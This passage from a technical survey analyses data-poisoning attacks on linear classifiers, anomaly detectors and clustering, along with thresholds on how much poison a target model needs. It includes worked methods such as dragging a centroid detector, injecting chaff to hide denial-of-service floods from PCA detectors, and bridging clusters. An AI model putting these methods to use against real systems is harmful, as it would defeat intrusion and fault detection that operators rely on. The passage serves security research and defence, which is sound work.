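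For the SVMs, the lower bounds were between 47% and 79% of the number of points that the online attack used. A better attack might reach the same models with fewer points, in some cases perhaps half as many. Even then, the increase in error on the MNIST digits would be well below ε. However, each bound applies to only one target model, and a different target with the same error could require fewer points. Suya and colleagues did not study how to choose the best target.

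### Doing without the bilevel problem

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, asked whether attacking a linear classifier requires solving the bilevel problem. Their heuristic, BetaPoisoning, places a poisoned point where examples of one class are most common and labels it as another class. This is meant to mix the classes until no straight boundary can separate them.

The attacker estimates how common a class is near a given point by adding up the point's similarity to examples of that class, with nearby examples counting most. The attacker then builds each poisoned point as a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusts the weights to maximize this estimate. For images, this means optimizing a few weights instead of hundreds or thousands of pixels. The attacker never trains a model and doesn't need the real training set, only data similar to it.

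Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with random label flips and with gradient attacks that solve the bilevel problem. The learners were linear SVMs and logistic regression, each trained on 400 images from a pair of MNIST digits or 300 from a pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos. The heuristic did about as much damage as the gradient attacks, and more when the learner had weak regularization. Cinà and colleagues also report that it ran much faster than the gradient attacks. When the target was logistic regression, the speed advantage was greater on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 features instead of 784.

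The comparison shows that the heuristic can match a slow gradient search, but not that it comes close to the worst case, because the gradient search may itself have stopped at a poor local maximum. Cinà and colleagues also did not include the KKT or min-max attacks, which had already removed much of the computation. In their own two-dimensional illustration, the most harmful location is far from where the heuristic places its points. Such placement can greatly increase the number of points an attacker needs. In the ten-point dataset, the attacker needs 21 points labeled −1 to reverse the classifier around x = 1, where the positive class is densest, compared with four at x = 6.

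The results also differ from those of Koh and colleagues on regularization. Cinà and colleagues found that stronger regularization made linear classifiers more robust. Koh and colleagues found that, on the Enron emails, it generally made attacks more damaging when the defender filtered points by their distance from the class centre. They suggest that a heavily regularized model cannot fit both the clean data and the poison, so it fits the clean data less well. The two teams used different data, attacks and defences, and neither result is a safe general rule for defenders.

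More recent work on convex learners uses more computation to find stronger attacks. The 2025 attack on ridge regression with categorical features and the 2026 reformulation for logistic regression search for the poison and the resulting model together, so unlike the KKT attack, they don't require the attacker to guess a target first. An exact search is infeasible for neural networks, so total gradient descent ascent approximates the hypergradient, and gradient canceling starts from target parameters.

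## Poisoning anomaly detectors and clustering

Some learners have no labels or responses for an attacker to falsify. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags anything too different. A clustering algorithm sorts data into groups of similar points. An attacker can still poison both, but damage has to be defined differently.

A detector can miss an attack (a false negative) or flag normal activity (a false positive). Barreno and colleagues call the first an integrity failure and the second an availability failure, but poisoning that causes either is indiscriminate if it makes the detector worse in general. Many attackers instead poison the detector so that it will later miss one particular attack they plan, which is preparation for evasion. Nobody can count clustering errors without knowing the real groups, so researchers usually compare the groupings before and after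 the attack.

### Dragging a centroid

A centroid detector stores the mean of its training points, called the centre, and flags any input that lies farther from it than a fixed radius. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) studies a version that keeps learning because normal network traffic changes over time. This detector updates the centre after every input it accepts and discards the inputs it flags. The attacker knows where the centre is and can send new data but cannot alter old data.

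A poisoned point outside the radius has no effect because the detector discards it. The best position is therefore at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the attack that the attacker eventually wants the detector to accept. The centre moves slightly towards the poisoned point and the edge moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point a little farther out.

How quickly this works depends on whether the detector discards old points. Suppose it starts with 100 points and a radius of 1. If it keeps every point, the first poisoned point moves the centre by 1/101, the second by 1/102, and so on, for a total of about ln(1 + k/100) after k points. If each new point instead replaces an average one, the detector always holds 100 points, so each poisoned point moves the centre by 1/100 and the total after k points is k/100.

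| Displacement in radii | Points needed if all are kept | Points needed if each replaces an average one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 | 14,741 | 500 |

The effort needed to shift the detector's centre grows exponentially with distance if the detector keeps all its data, but only linearly if it discards old points as new ones arrive. Designers discard old data so that the detector can adapt, but this also makes a long-distance attack much easier. The attacker makes similarly steady progress whether the detector drops a random point or the oldest one. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored point nearest to each new one, which should keep the stored data diverse. In simulations the centre still moved linearly, and with high-dimensional data it moved even faster than when new points replaced average ones.

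Over short distances, a detector that forgets old data is almost as hard to poison as one that keeps everything. Kloft and Laskov tested the method on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, along with 20 real exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code). The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. In the 100-point example, a displacement of 0.18 radii takes 20 points if the detector keeps everything and 18 if it forgets, so remembering all the data would have done little to protect this detector.

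An attacker with full control of the incoming data needed to add poisoned requests numbering 2% to 35% of the 250 initial training points. These requests also had to be valid. The detector represented each request by its three-byte sequences, and finding the request that best matches a given set of sequences is NP-hard, so Kloft and Laskov approximated the ideal points by joining pieces of ordinary requests. They suggest hiding the result in a part of the message that the server ignores.

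### When the attacker controls only some of the traffic

Normally, honest traffic keeps arriving during an attack and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming points, n the number of points the detector remembers, and D the displacement so far in radii. A poisoned point pushes the centre out by 1/n, while a normal point pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when

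ν = (1 − ν) · D, and therefore D = ν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove that an attacker who controls a fraction ε of the traffic can move the centre by an expected distance of at most ε/(1 − ε) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by at most 0.053 radii and one with 50% by at most one radius, while five radii would take about 83%. A longer memory slows the attack but does not change the limit.

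This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every normal point. In practice, once the accepted region has moved, some normal points fall outside it and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that resets the detector if its false-positive rate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5% and the attacker controls 5% of the traffic, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

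For the 20 exploits, the formula predicts that the attacker needs between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Simulations closely matched these predictions. The most distant exploit, predicted to need 15.2%, got through when the attacker had 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. Kloft and Laskov point out that generating this much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on a busy site. It could be cheap on a site with few visitors.

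Kloft and Laskov class their attack as an integrity attack because its purpose is to get one chosen exploit accepted. An indiscriminate attacker could use the same technique. If the centre moves by more than two radii, the new accepted region no longer overlaps the old one, and the detector rejects everything it used to accept. The false-positive safeguard should work especially well against this, because the attack succeeds only by causing false alarms.

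### Adding variance to network traffic

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. A network operator can use it to describe traffic on many links at once, because a few directions usually account for most of the normal variation. A PCA-based detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large.

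An attacker can exploit the fact that PCA treats large variation as normal. Suppose two links carry unrelated traffic with variances of 9 and 4, and the detector keeps only one direction, the first link's. A surge on the second link then appears entirely in the remainder. If the attacker adds enough irregular traffic to raise the second link's variance above 9, PCA keeps that link's direction instead, and a surge there leaves no remainder. Adding a constant amount of traffic would not work, because PCA subtracts the average first.

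Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested this idea on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The attacker plans a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic, along a particular route. For a week beforehand, the attacker sends extra traffic, known as chaff, along the same route. The operator retrains the detector on that week's data, and the attacker launches the flood the following week.

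Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, compared attackers with different amounts of information:

- An uninformed attacker decides at random whether to add a fixed amount of chaff at each moment.
- A locally informed attacker sees the current traffic on the link where the chaff enters. This attacker adds chaff only when traffic is above a chosen level, usually the average, and adds more the higher it is.
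- A globally informed attacker sees every link, knows future traffic and can add chaff anywhere.

The locally informed attacker adds more chaff when traffic is already heavy, which raises the variance more than random additions of the same average size. Rubinstein and colleagues consider the globally informed attacker unrealistic and include it to find the limits of the method. In their approximate solution, even this attacker does best by adding chaff only along the route of the planned flood.

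Damage here means the proportion of simulated floods that the detector misses, averaged over all 144 routes and every five-minute interval in a week. Without poisoning, the detector missed about 4%. In the 2008 tests, 4% extra traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and 10% extra raised it to 24%. With the same 10%, the globally informed attacker of 2009 raised it to 38%. That attacker could push the rate above 90%, but needed about 30% extra traffic, which an operator would probably notice.

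In what Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and adds more each week over several weeks. The operator removes any anomalies the detector finds before retraining it, but some of the chaff gets through. The retrained detector therefore treats slightly more variation as normal and lets more chaff into the following week's data. In the 2008 paper, raising traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

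The gradual attack is harder to evaluate on real data. For the 2009 tests, Rubinstein and colleagues simulated several weeks of stable traffic because the real Abilene traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently from week to week. They argue that stable traffic should be easy for the detector, so failures there are strong evidence against it. But a detector that already fails on ordinary changes in traffic is a serious problem for an operator even without an attacker.

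They also proposed a replacement for PCA that measures variation by the median distance from the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. This replacement was much less sensitive to chaff. Keeping more principal components did not help, according to the 2008 paper.

These attacks mainly prepare for later evasion, since the attacker adds chaff along the route of a planned flood. They can also do general damage. With moderate amounts of chaff, the PCA detector's ability to tell floods from normal traffic began to approach random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues did not study poisoning meant to cause false alarms, which they left to future work.

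The thesis *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* also studies poisoning that helps an attacker evade detection later. For three other kinds of detector, it estimates the minimum number of poisoned points an attacker would need to make a given attack look normal. An operator can use these estimates to identify which attacks could be hidden with few poisoned points.

### Contaminated training data at a water plant

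Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested a more general kind of poisoning on 11 detectors, including two neural networks. They used sensor and control data recorded at a water-treatment testbed during normal operation and during attacks. Each detector trained only on supposedly normal data, into which the attacker had inserted recorded attacks. The same contamination could happen by accident if someone mislabeled part of a plant's archive. The poisoning fraction ε ranged from 1% to 10%.

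The two neural networks are autoencoders, which compress an input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data should reconstruct attacks poorly, so a large reconstruction error signals an anomaly. If the training data contain attacks, the network may learn to reconstruct those too. One network evaluates each moment separately, while the other, an LSTM autoencoder, evaluates sequences of 30 measurements.

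Ozbek and colleagues measured damage by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real attacks with the share of attacks that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. Attacks make up about 12% of the test data for the detectors that judge single moments, so one that flagged everything would score about 0.22. The table shows results for eight of the detectors, averaged over three runs.

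| Detector | What it treats as anomalous | Clean F1 | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Sequences it reconstructs poorly | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Points in sparser regions than their neighbours | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | Points whose neighbours lie in similar directions | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | Single moments it reconstructs poorly | 0.87 | 0.30 |
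| Nearest neighbours | Points far from their fifth-nearest training point | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | Points outside a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| PCA | Points with a large remainder | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | Points that random splits isolate quickly | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The five detectors that did best on clean data degraded the most under poisoning. With attacks chosen at random and ε at 1%, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score fell to about 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's to 0.44. The simpler autoencoder's score declined gradually, reaching 0.57 when ε was 10%. Each of the three detectors that rely on nearby points missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one test.

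Much of the difference comes from how these detectors work. A nearest-neighbour detector classifies an attack as normal if five similar ones are already in its training data, no matter how many normal points surround them. PCA and the isolation forest summarize the data more broadly, so a few scattered attacks have less influence.

The experiment probably overstates the damage in some cases. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so adjacent moments from the same attack could end up in both the training and test data. An injected attack might then be almost identical to one in the test data, which is ideal for poisoning a nearest-neighbour detector. The LSTM autoencoder was tested on a later period, but its poison came from the pool for the other detectors, which could include moments from that test period.

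There are also reasons to be cautious about PCA's small loss. Ozbek and colleagues injected existing attacks that weren't designed for any particular detector, whereas Rubinstein and colleagues designed their chaff to shift the directions that PCA keeps. PCA's stability at the water plant shows that it can tolerate badly curated data, but an attacker who understands PCA could do much more harm. The defender also had clean, labelled data for setting each detector's alarm threshold, which many plants would not have.

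Ozbek and colleagues tried two other kinds of poison. The first consisted of the attacks closest to the average normal measurement. It usually did less harm than random attacks when ε was low, but it severely harmed the three neighbour-based detectors when ε was 10%. The second added random noise to normal measurements and had little effect. The noise was only 15% of each feature's normal standard deviation, so this result doesn't rule out damage from larger or coordinated changes.

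This study comes closest among the detector studies here to measuring an indiscriminate attack. The poison is not meant to help one chosen attack evade detection, and the F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms across the whole test set.

### Building bridges between clusters

Single-linkage clustering starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest points. The algorithm stops merging once all remaining clusters are farther apart than a cutoff distance chosen by the user.

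An attacker can exploit this rule by placing a few points in the gap. Suppose two clusters of 1,000 points each are 5 units apart at their closest, and the cutoff is 2. Two evenly spaced points divide the gap into three steps of about 1.67, each below the cutoff, so the algorithm merges everything into one cluster. The poisoning fraction is only 0.1%, and it would be smaller if the clusters had more points, because the number of poisoned points needed depends only on the gap and the cutoff.

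One way to measure the damage is to count the pairs of original points that were in the same cluster before the attack and in different clusters after it, or the reverse. In this example, 1,000,000 of the 1,999,000 pairs change, or about half. This measure doesn't require knowing the true groups, but it does require a clustering of the data without the poison. A user who has only the poisoned result may see one large cluster and conclude that the data contain no distinct groups.

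*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018), first published by Biggio and colleagues in 2013, describes this weakness. In its experiments on real data, an attacker who controlled a very small fraction of the input could significantly damage single-linkage clustering. The paper attributes this to the algorithm's reliance on the closest points. Two points in the gap would barely affect an algorithm that used the average distance between clusters. A user could also choose a smaller cutoff, but this might split real groups that contain gaps.

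Merging clusters in this way is an indiscriminate attack, because it changes the grouping of points the attacker has no particular interest in. The same paper found that single linkage is also vulnerable when attackers slightly alter their own samples. Doing this to hide the samples in a harmless cluster is closer to evasion.

*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2018) applies bridge attacks to malicious programs grouped by their behaviour. With many clusters, the attacker must choose which gap to bridge next. The most thorough method is a greedy search, like the one Paudice and colleagues used for label flips. It adds each candidate point in turn, reruns the clustering and keeps the point that most increases the attacker's objective. A faster version avoids rerunning the clustering for every candidate.

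The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that these attacks assume access to the data and detailed knowledge of the features and the clustering algorithm. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) presented an attack that works without knowing the algorithm. The attacker can only submit data and observe the resulting clusters, and uses them to search for harmful changes within set limits. They found that both individual clustering algorithms and ensembles, which combine several clusterings, were sensitive to the altered samples. Hiding the algorithm therefore offers little protection if an attacker can query it freely.

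## Which model parameters poisoned data can produce

An attacker who wants to produce a particular harmful model needs to know whether any poisoned data can do so. Suya and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of poisoned points required, but computing it involves comparing the target with specific other models. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu derive a threshold that depends only on the target and the clean data. For many linear models, this threshold is the exact poisoning fraction at which the target becomes achievable.

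### The condition for a reachable target

Let g be the average gradient of the loss over the clean data, calculated at the target parameters w, and let p be the average gradient over the poisoned data at the same parameters. The target is reachable if some permitted poison satisfies

g + ε · p = 0

The KKT attack looks for poison that satisfies this equation. The theory asks whether such poison exists, however hard it may be to find.

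If a target is reachable at one value of ε, it is also reachable at any larger value, because the attacker can add copies of the whole mixture of clean and poisoned points, whose gradients already cancel. But some targets are unreachable even if ε is infinite (Lu, 2025, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*). Suppose a logistic regression has a single weight, and the attacker may only add points whose label and feature have the same sign. Every such point pushes the weight up, so no amount of poison can make it negative.

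### Why least squares has no threshold

For least squares, one example with features x and response y has the gradient (w·x − y)x, where w·x is the model's prediction. The attacker can give every poisoned point the features x = g and the response y = w·g + 1/ε. Each poisoned point then has the gradient −g/ε, and together they cancel the clean gradient g. This works for any target and any ε above zero if features and responses are unrestricted.

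A smaller ε requires more extreme poison. To get a weight of −0.05 from the ten-point dataset, the attacker can add one point at x = 6 with a response of −4.3. With ten times as many clean points in the same positions, that point would need a response of −40.3.

Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero. Lu, Kamath and Yu prove a stronger result: a vanishing amount of poison can produce any chosen parameters, even if it all sits at a single point. Their argument covers every unbounded convex loss that depends only on the prediction error, including the Huber loss. Huber regression resisted the attack on warfarin data described earlier, but that attack left the features unchanged. An attacker who can set the features freely can move a point far enough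 out to make up for the limited influence of its error.

The result depends on the attacker being free to choose any response value. If every response must be +1 or −1, as in classification, a single point under the squared loss can offset at most 0.25 of w·g, so reaching the target requires an ε of at least w·g/0.25. For a weight of −0.05 on the ten-point data, the minimum ε is 48%, or 4.8 poisoned points at x = 10.

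### The threshold for logistic regression

Logistic regression has a similar limit. Write z for an example's features multiplied by its label, so that w·z is positive when the target model classifies the example correctly. The gradient of the log loss on that example is

−z / (1 + e^(w·z))

The threshold follows in three steps:

1. Take the inner product of the reachability condition with w, which gives w·g + ε(w·p) = 0.
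2. Write t for w·z. One poisoned example contributes −t/(1 + e^t) to w·p, and this is never below −0.2785.
3. If w·g is positive, the poison must therefore satisfy ε ≥ w·g/0.2785.

The limit in step 2 comes from two opposing effects. When w·g is positive, training on the clean data would shrink or reverse the target weights, so the poison has to pull them outward. Only examples that the target classifies correctly do this. An example farther from the boundary has more leverage, but the target gives its label a higher probability, so the error is smaller. The combined effect is greatest at t ≈ 1.28, where it equals W(1/e) ≈ 0.2785. The Lambert function W(a) is the solution v of v·e^v = a.

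The full threshold is

τ = max(w·g / W(1/e), 0)

The derivation shows only that ε must be at least τ. To show that τ is also enough, Lu, Kamath and Yu place all the poison along the direction of g. The poison's gradient then also points along g, so cancelling the part along w cancels the rest. This requires unrestricted inputs. If inputs are restricted, τ is still a lower limit, but the attacker may need much more poison.

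Other losses for linear classifiers have similar limits with different constants, such as 1 for the hinge loss and about 0.37 for the exponential loss.

The same constants appeared earlier in research on machine teaching. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) calculates the smallest training set that makes a learner reach exact target parameters. The teacher has no clean data to overcome, but the learner penalizes large weights, and the gradient of that penalty takes the place of g. With a penalty of half the squared length of the weights, no intercept and a target of length 2, the teacher needs one example for ridge regression, 4 for an SVM and 15 for logistic regression. If only the decision boundary has to be right, one example is enough for the SVM and for logistic regression, because the teacher can choose a shorter target.

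### Smaller weights need less poison

A logistic regression with one weight and no intercept shows how much the target's size matters. If the label times the feature equals 2 for every clean point, then every negative weight misclassifies all the clean data.

For a target of −1, the clean gradient is −1.76, so w·g is 1.76 and τ is about 6.3, which means the attacker needs more than six poisoned points for each clean one. For a target of −0.01, w·g is 0.0101 and τ is 0.036. The table gives the best position for the poison (label times feature) and the ε required with and without a limit on that position.

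| Target weight | Best position | ε with no limit | ε if poison stays within ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.28 | 630% | 630% |
| −0.1 | −12.8 | 39% | 122% |
| −0.01 | −128 | 3.6% | 102% |
| −0.001 | −1,278 | 0.36% | 100.2% |

All four targets give zero accuracy, but the ones smaller in magnitude make far less confident predictions. At −1 the model gives the wrong class a probability of 88%, and at −0.01 only 50.5%. The poison for the −0.01 target lies 64 times farther out than any clean point, so a simple range check would catch it. If the poison has to stay within the clean range, the attacker needs slightly more poisoned points than clean ones.

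Lu, Kamath and Yu acknowledge this effect and attribute it to a mismatch between training and testing. Halving all of a linear classifier's weights changes its training loss but not its predictions. For one harmful logistic-regression target on MNIST, halving the weights reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54.

They also give an example with three clean points, at −1, 0 and 1, where only the middle one has a negative label. The best logistic regression ignores the feature and gives every point a two-thirds probability of being positive. Doubling its parameters requires an ε of about 67%. Any positive amount of poison is enough to halve them, because the clean data then pull the parameters away from zero. All three models misclassify only the middle point, so only their confidence explains the different thresholds.

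### A threshold for one target does not cover every harmful model

These examples limit what a defender can conclude about security from τ. If ε is below τ, the attacker cannot produce that exact target model, but may still produce another that does just as much harm. To rule out a given loss of accuracy, a defender would have to check every model that causes it.

With unrestricted inputs, that check would usually fail for logistic regression, because shrinking the target weights towards zero also shrinks τ towards zero without changing the predictions. In the one-weight example, an attacker with any positive ε can therefore reverse the classifier by moving the poison far enough out. For exact parameters, logistic regression has a threshold and least squares has none, but this difference largely disappears when the attacker only wants wrong predictions.

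A loss function can rule out many target parameters and still leave a model vulnerable to poisoning. Lu, Kamath and Yu describe an unusual smooth loss that is zero for every correctly classified example, whatever its distance from the boundary. Such examples cannot pull the weights away from zero, so if a target misclassifies any clean point, no poison can produce it unless the attacker replaces all the clean data. Poisoning can still make the classifier useless, because the loss is also zero when all the weights are zero. In the one-weight example, a single poisoned point at −2 makes zero the only weight with no loss, and a classifier with zero weight cannot tell the classes apart. Lu, Kamath and Yu doubt that the loss is sensible in practice.

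### Why convex learners are fragile

The theory helps explain why small amounts of poison can do so much damage to linear models trained with convex losses. The argument has three premises:

- **Convexity:** any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum, so the attacker only has to balance gradients.
- **Shared weights:** the same weights serve every input, so poison in one place affects predictions everywhere.
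- **Distant inputs:** poisoned points may lie far from the clean data, which gives each one more leverage.

Removing one premise at a time from the one-weight example shows how much each contributes.

**Without convexity**, the attacker loses the guarantee of success. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^t), is not convex. With this loss, poison at −128 and an ε of 2.3% make the gradient zero at a weight of −0.01, which is a local minimum, and at +0.01, which is a local maximum. Training that starts at zero and takes small steps ends at −0.01, where every prediction is wrong, but if it starts at 0.1, the weight keeps growing and every prediction is right. The total loss at large positive weights is about 1/22 of the loss at −0.01, but training with small steps doesn't reach those weights if it starts below +0.01. With the log loss, which is convex, and an ε of 3.6%, small enough steps lead to −0.01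 from any starting point.

Liu and Zhu show that, even with a convex loss, the learner may settle on parameters the attacker did not choose unless the training examples and the penalty together determine the parameters in every direction.

**Without shared weights**, distant poison stops working. Suppose the model uses one weight for inputs within 10 units of zero and another for inputs beyond that. Poison at −128 changes only the outer weight, which the clean points never use. To make the inner weight negative, the attacker has to place poison within 10 units of zero, which takes an ε of more than 20%. An attacker who wants errors in many separate regions must add poison to each one. This is consistent with Müller and colleagues' finding that a neural network's error barely changed when they put poison in the empty corners of the feature space.

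Poison placed among the clean data can still harm a flexible model. Xiao and colleagues found that well-chosen label flips could distort a curved SVM boundary even more than a straight one.

Without distant inputs, the attacker needs many more points. In a one-weight logistic regression with no intercept, the trained weight has the same sign as the sum of label times feature over all the data. This product averages 2 over the clean data, so poisoned points with a product of −R reverse the classifier only if ε is above 2/R. This threshold is 1% when R is 200, 10% when R is 20 and 100% when R is 2.

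Limiting poison to the range of the clean data protects some datasets much more than others. In the ten-point dataset, label times feature also averages 2, but the farthest points are at 6. Poison within that range can reverse the classifier once ε exceeds 33%, whereas ε must exceed 100% when all the clean points are at 2.

Changing the representation can impose a similar limit. Lu, Kamath and Yu extend their thresholds to kernel methods by replacing each input with its position in the kernel's feature space. But an RBF kernel maps every input to a point at the same distance from the origin, so the attacker cannot place poison far out there. The threshold is still a minimum for the amount of poison needed, but the attacker may need much more.

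Shared weights and distant inputs let a small amount of poison have a large effect, and convexity ensures that a learner trained to completion reaches the parameters the attacker intended.

### More than two classes

A model with c classes has a separate set of weights for each class. For a linear model, the reachability condition becomes a set of c × c equations. Lu, Kamath and Yu reduce these to one by adding up the diagonal terms. For cross-entropy, the multiclass version of the log loss, this gives

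ε ≥ τ(c) = max(⟨w, g⟩ / W((c − 1)/e), 0)

where ⟨w, g⟩ multiplies each weight by its clean gradient and adds up the results. The denominator is 0.2785 for two classes, about 1.10 for ten and about 3.15 for 200. One poisoned example can therefore offset more of the clean gradient when there are more classes, because it affects the scores of all the classes at once.

With more than two classes, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. Poison can satisfy the summed equation without satisfying each individual equation, just as numbers can add up to zero without each being zero.

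In their main multiclass experiments, Lu, Kamath and Yu report τ(2) instead of τ(c) because they found that it better predicted when their attack succeeded. One of their targets for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, has a reported threshold of 129% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The proven lower limit is 33%, so the theory does not rule out an attack that produces this target with an ε between 33% and 129%.

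### Why the condition is weaker for neural networks

A neural network's earlier layers turn its input into features, and its final linear layer turns these features into class scores. The multiclass condition applies to the final layer. If the poison cannot cancel the clean gradient there, it cannot produce the target network.

Meeting the condition may still not be enough, for several reasons:

- The same poison must cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which contain most of the parameters in many networks.
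- The final layer may need poison with features that no permitted input can produce. Many networks output only non-negative features, for example, while the poison that works for a linear model may need negative ones.
- The loss is not convex, so the gradient can also be zero at a maximum, at a saddle point or at a poor local minimum.

Lu adds the condition that the number of distinct poisoned points must be at least the rank (the number of independent directions) of the final layer's clean gradient. With ten classes and cross-entropy loss, the rank is at most nine, so an attacker could easily meet this condition. It covers only the final layer and does not specify how many copies of each point the attacker needs.

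The thresholds are therefore more useful for ruling out particular network targets than for predicting success. Lu, Kamath and Yu find actual poison with gradient canceling, which adjusts the poisoned inputs to make the total gradient at the target as small as possible. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* instead constructs data points that reproduce malicious gradients, without first checking whether a chosen target is reachable.

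### Where training actually ends

The reachability condition describes a possible end point of training but not the training process. Lu, Kamath and Yu note that the definition could also include requirements on curvature or stability. The one-weight example shows why these requirements might matter even for a convex learner.

With poison at −128 and an ε of 3.6%, the average training loss has a curvature of about 99 at its global minimum, the target of −0.01. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can settle there only if the step size is below 2/99, or about 0.02. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, the weight ends up cycling through about −0.31, −0.19, −0.07 and +0.03. The final model gets everything wrong, as the attacker wants, if training stops at one of the three negative values, and everything right if it stops at +0.03.

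*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) defines parameters as reachable if training could end at them after an attacker changed or replaced up to a given number of examples. The definition fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data, the step size and the number of steps. Because it covers the whole training run, a target with zero gradient may be unreachable if no permitted poison leads there from the starting point, and a target with a nonzero gradient may be reachable if training stops before it converges.

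Calculating exactly which parameters poisoned data can produce is intractable for all but the simplest models. Sosnin and colleagues instead calculate a larger set that is certain to contain them all, an approach already used in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). In the simplest version, they keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter and widen these limits at every training step to allow for the worst possible poison. If every model within the final limits reaches a given accuracy, no attack of the assumed kind can push the trained model below it.

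This avoids checking harmful targets one by one, but the limits can become too wide to be useful. Because they treat each parameter separately, they include combinations that no training run could produce, and the excess carries over from one step to the next. A failed check may therefore reflect loose limits instead of a real attack. The guarantee also applies only to the training run that the defender analysed, not to one with a different starting point or data order.

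## Which datasets and linear learners are easy to poison

The same attack can do far more damage to one dataset than to another. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya and colleagues ran the influence, KKT, min-max and online attacks against undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression. With ε at 3%, the strongest attack raised an SVM's error by 2.7 points on the MNIST digits 6 and 9, 3.2 points on Adult (census records), and 31.9 points on the Enron emails. The four attacks mostly did similar damage to any one dataset, which suggests the differences come from the data.

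Four similar results do not prove that a dataset is robust, since all four attacks could share a weakness. Suya and colleagues therefore defined an optimal attack, which uses whichever set of poisoned points, among those allowed by the permitted set and ε, gives the retrained model the highest error on new inputs. Nobody knows how to find this attack for a realistic dataset, but some of its properties can be proved. With a suitable loss and enough training data, the error it causes approaches a fixed value that depends on the underlying distribution, not the particular sample. It also never becomes weaker as ε grows, provided the clean points are permitted. Several of the tested attacks did less harm to Enron at higher values of ε, so they cannot have been optimal.

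### Separation, spread and width

A linear classifier gives each input a score, w·x + b, and predicts its sign. Only an input's position along the weight vector w affects the prediction. Suya and colleagues took w from the clean model and measured three quantities along it:

- The separation is the distance between the mean scores of the two classes.
- The spread is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, with the variances of the two classes averaged.
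- The width is the difference between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted point can have.

Doubling the weight vector w doubles the separation, spread and width without changing any prediction, so only their ratios are comparable across datasets. If separation is large relative to spread, few clean points lie near the boundary, and a small shift in the boundary causes few errors. If separation is large relative to width, the attacker cannot place poison far beyond the clean data.

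### The optimal attack in one dimension

Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack exactly for a simple model. Each input is a single number, and the two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means γ₁ < γ₂ and the same standard deviation σ. The learner minimizes the hinge loss and can choose any bias b, but the weight w must be +1 or −1. Poisoned points can have either label and lie anywhere from −u to u.

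The best poison sits at the two ends with the wrong labels, +1 at −u and −1 at u. If there is enough of it, the learner switches from w = +1 to w = −1. The error then becomes

Φ((γ₂ − γ₁) / 2σ)

where Φ(t) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below t. This equals one minus the clean error, so a reversal does the most damage to the classes that were easiest to tell apart. If w stays at +1, the poison only shifts the boundary by some distance s, and the error is

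½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ + 2s) / 2σ) + ½Φ((γ₁ − γ₂ − 2s) / 2σ)

The condition for a reversal is simplest when the means lie at equal distances on either side of zero. The attacker then puts half the poison at each end, and the sign flips if

ε(1 + u) ≥ L(−1) − L(+1)

Here L(w) is the average clean hinge loss at weight w with b = 0. The left side is the loss the poison adds at w = +1, since each poisoned point has a loss of 1 + u there and none at w = −1. The right side is the extra loss on the clean data from reversing the classifier. When the means are not centred, the attacker may need to split the poison unevenly, which adds terms.

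The table applies these formulas to means of −5 and 5 with ε at 3%.

| σ | Clean error | Error if the boundary shifts | Error if the sign flips | u needed for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 84.1% | 188 |
| 2.5 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 97.7% | 197 |
| 1 | Below 0.001% | 0.3% | Above 99.999% | 199 |

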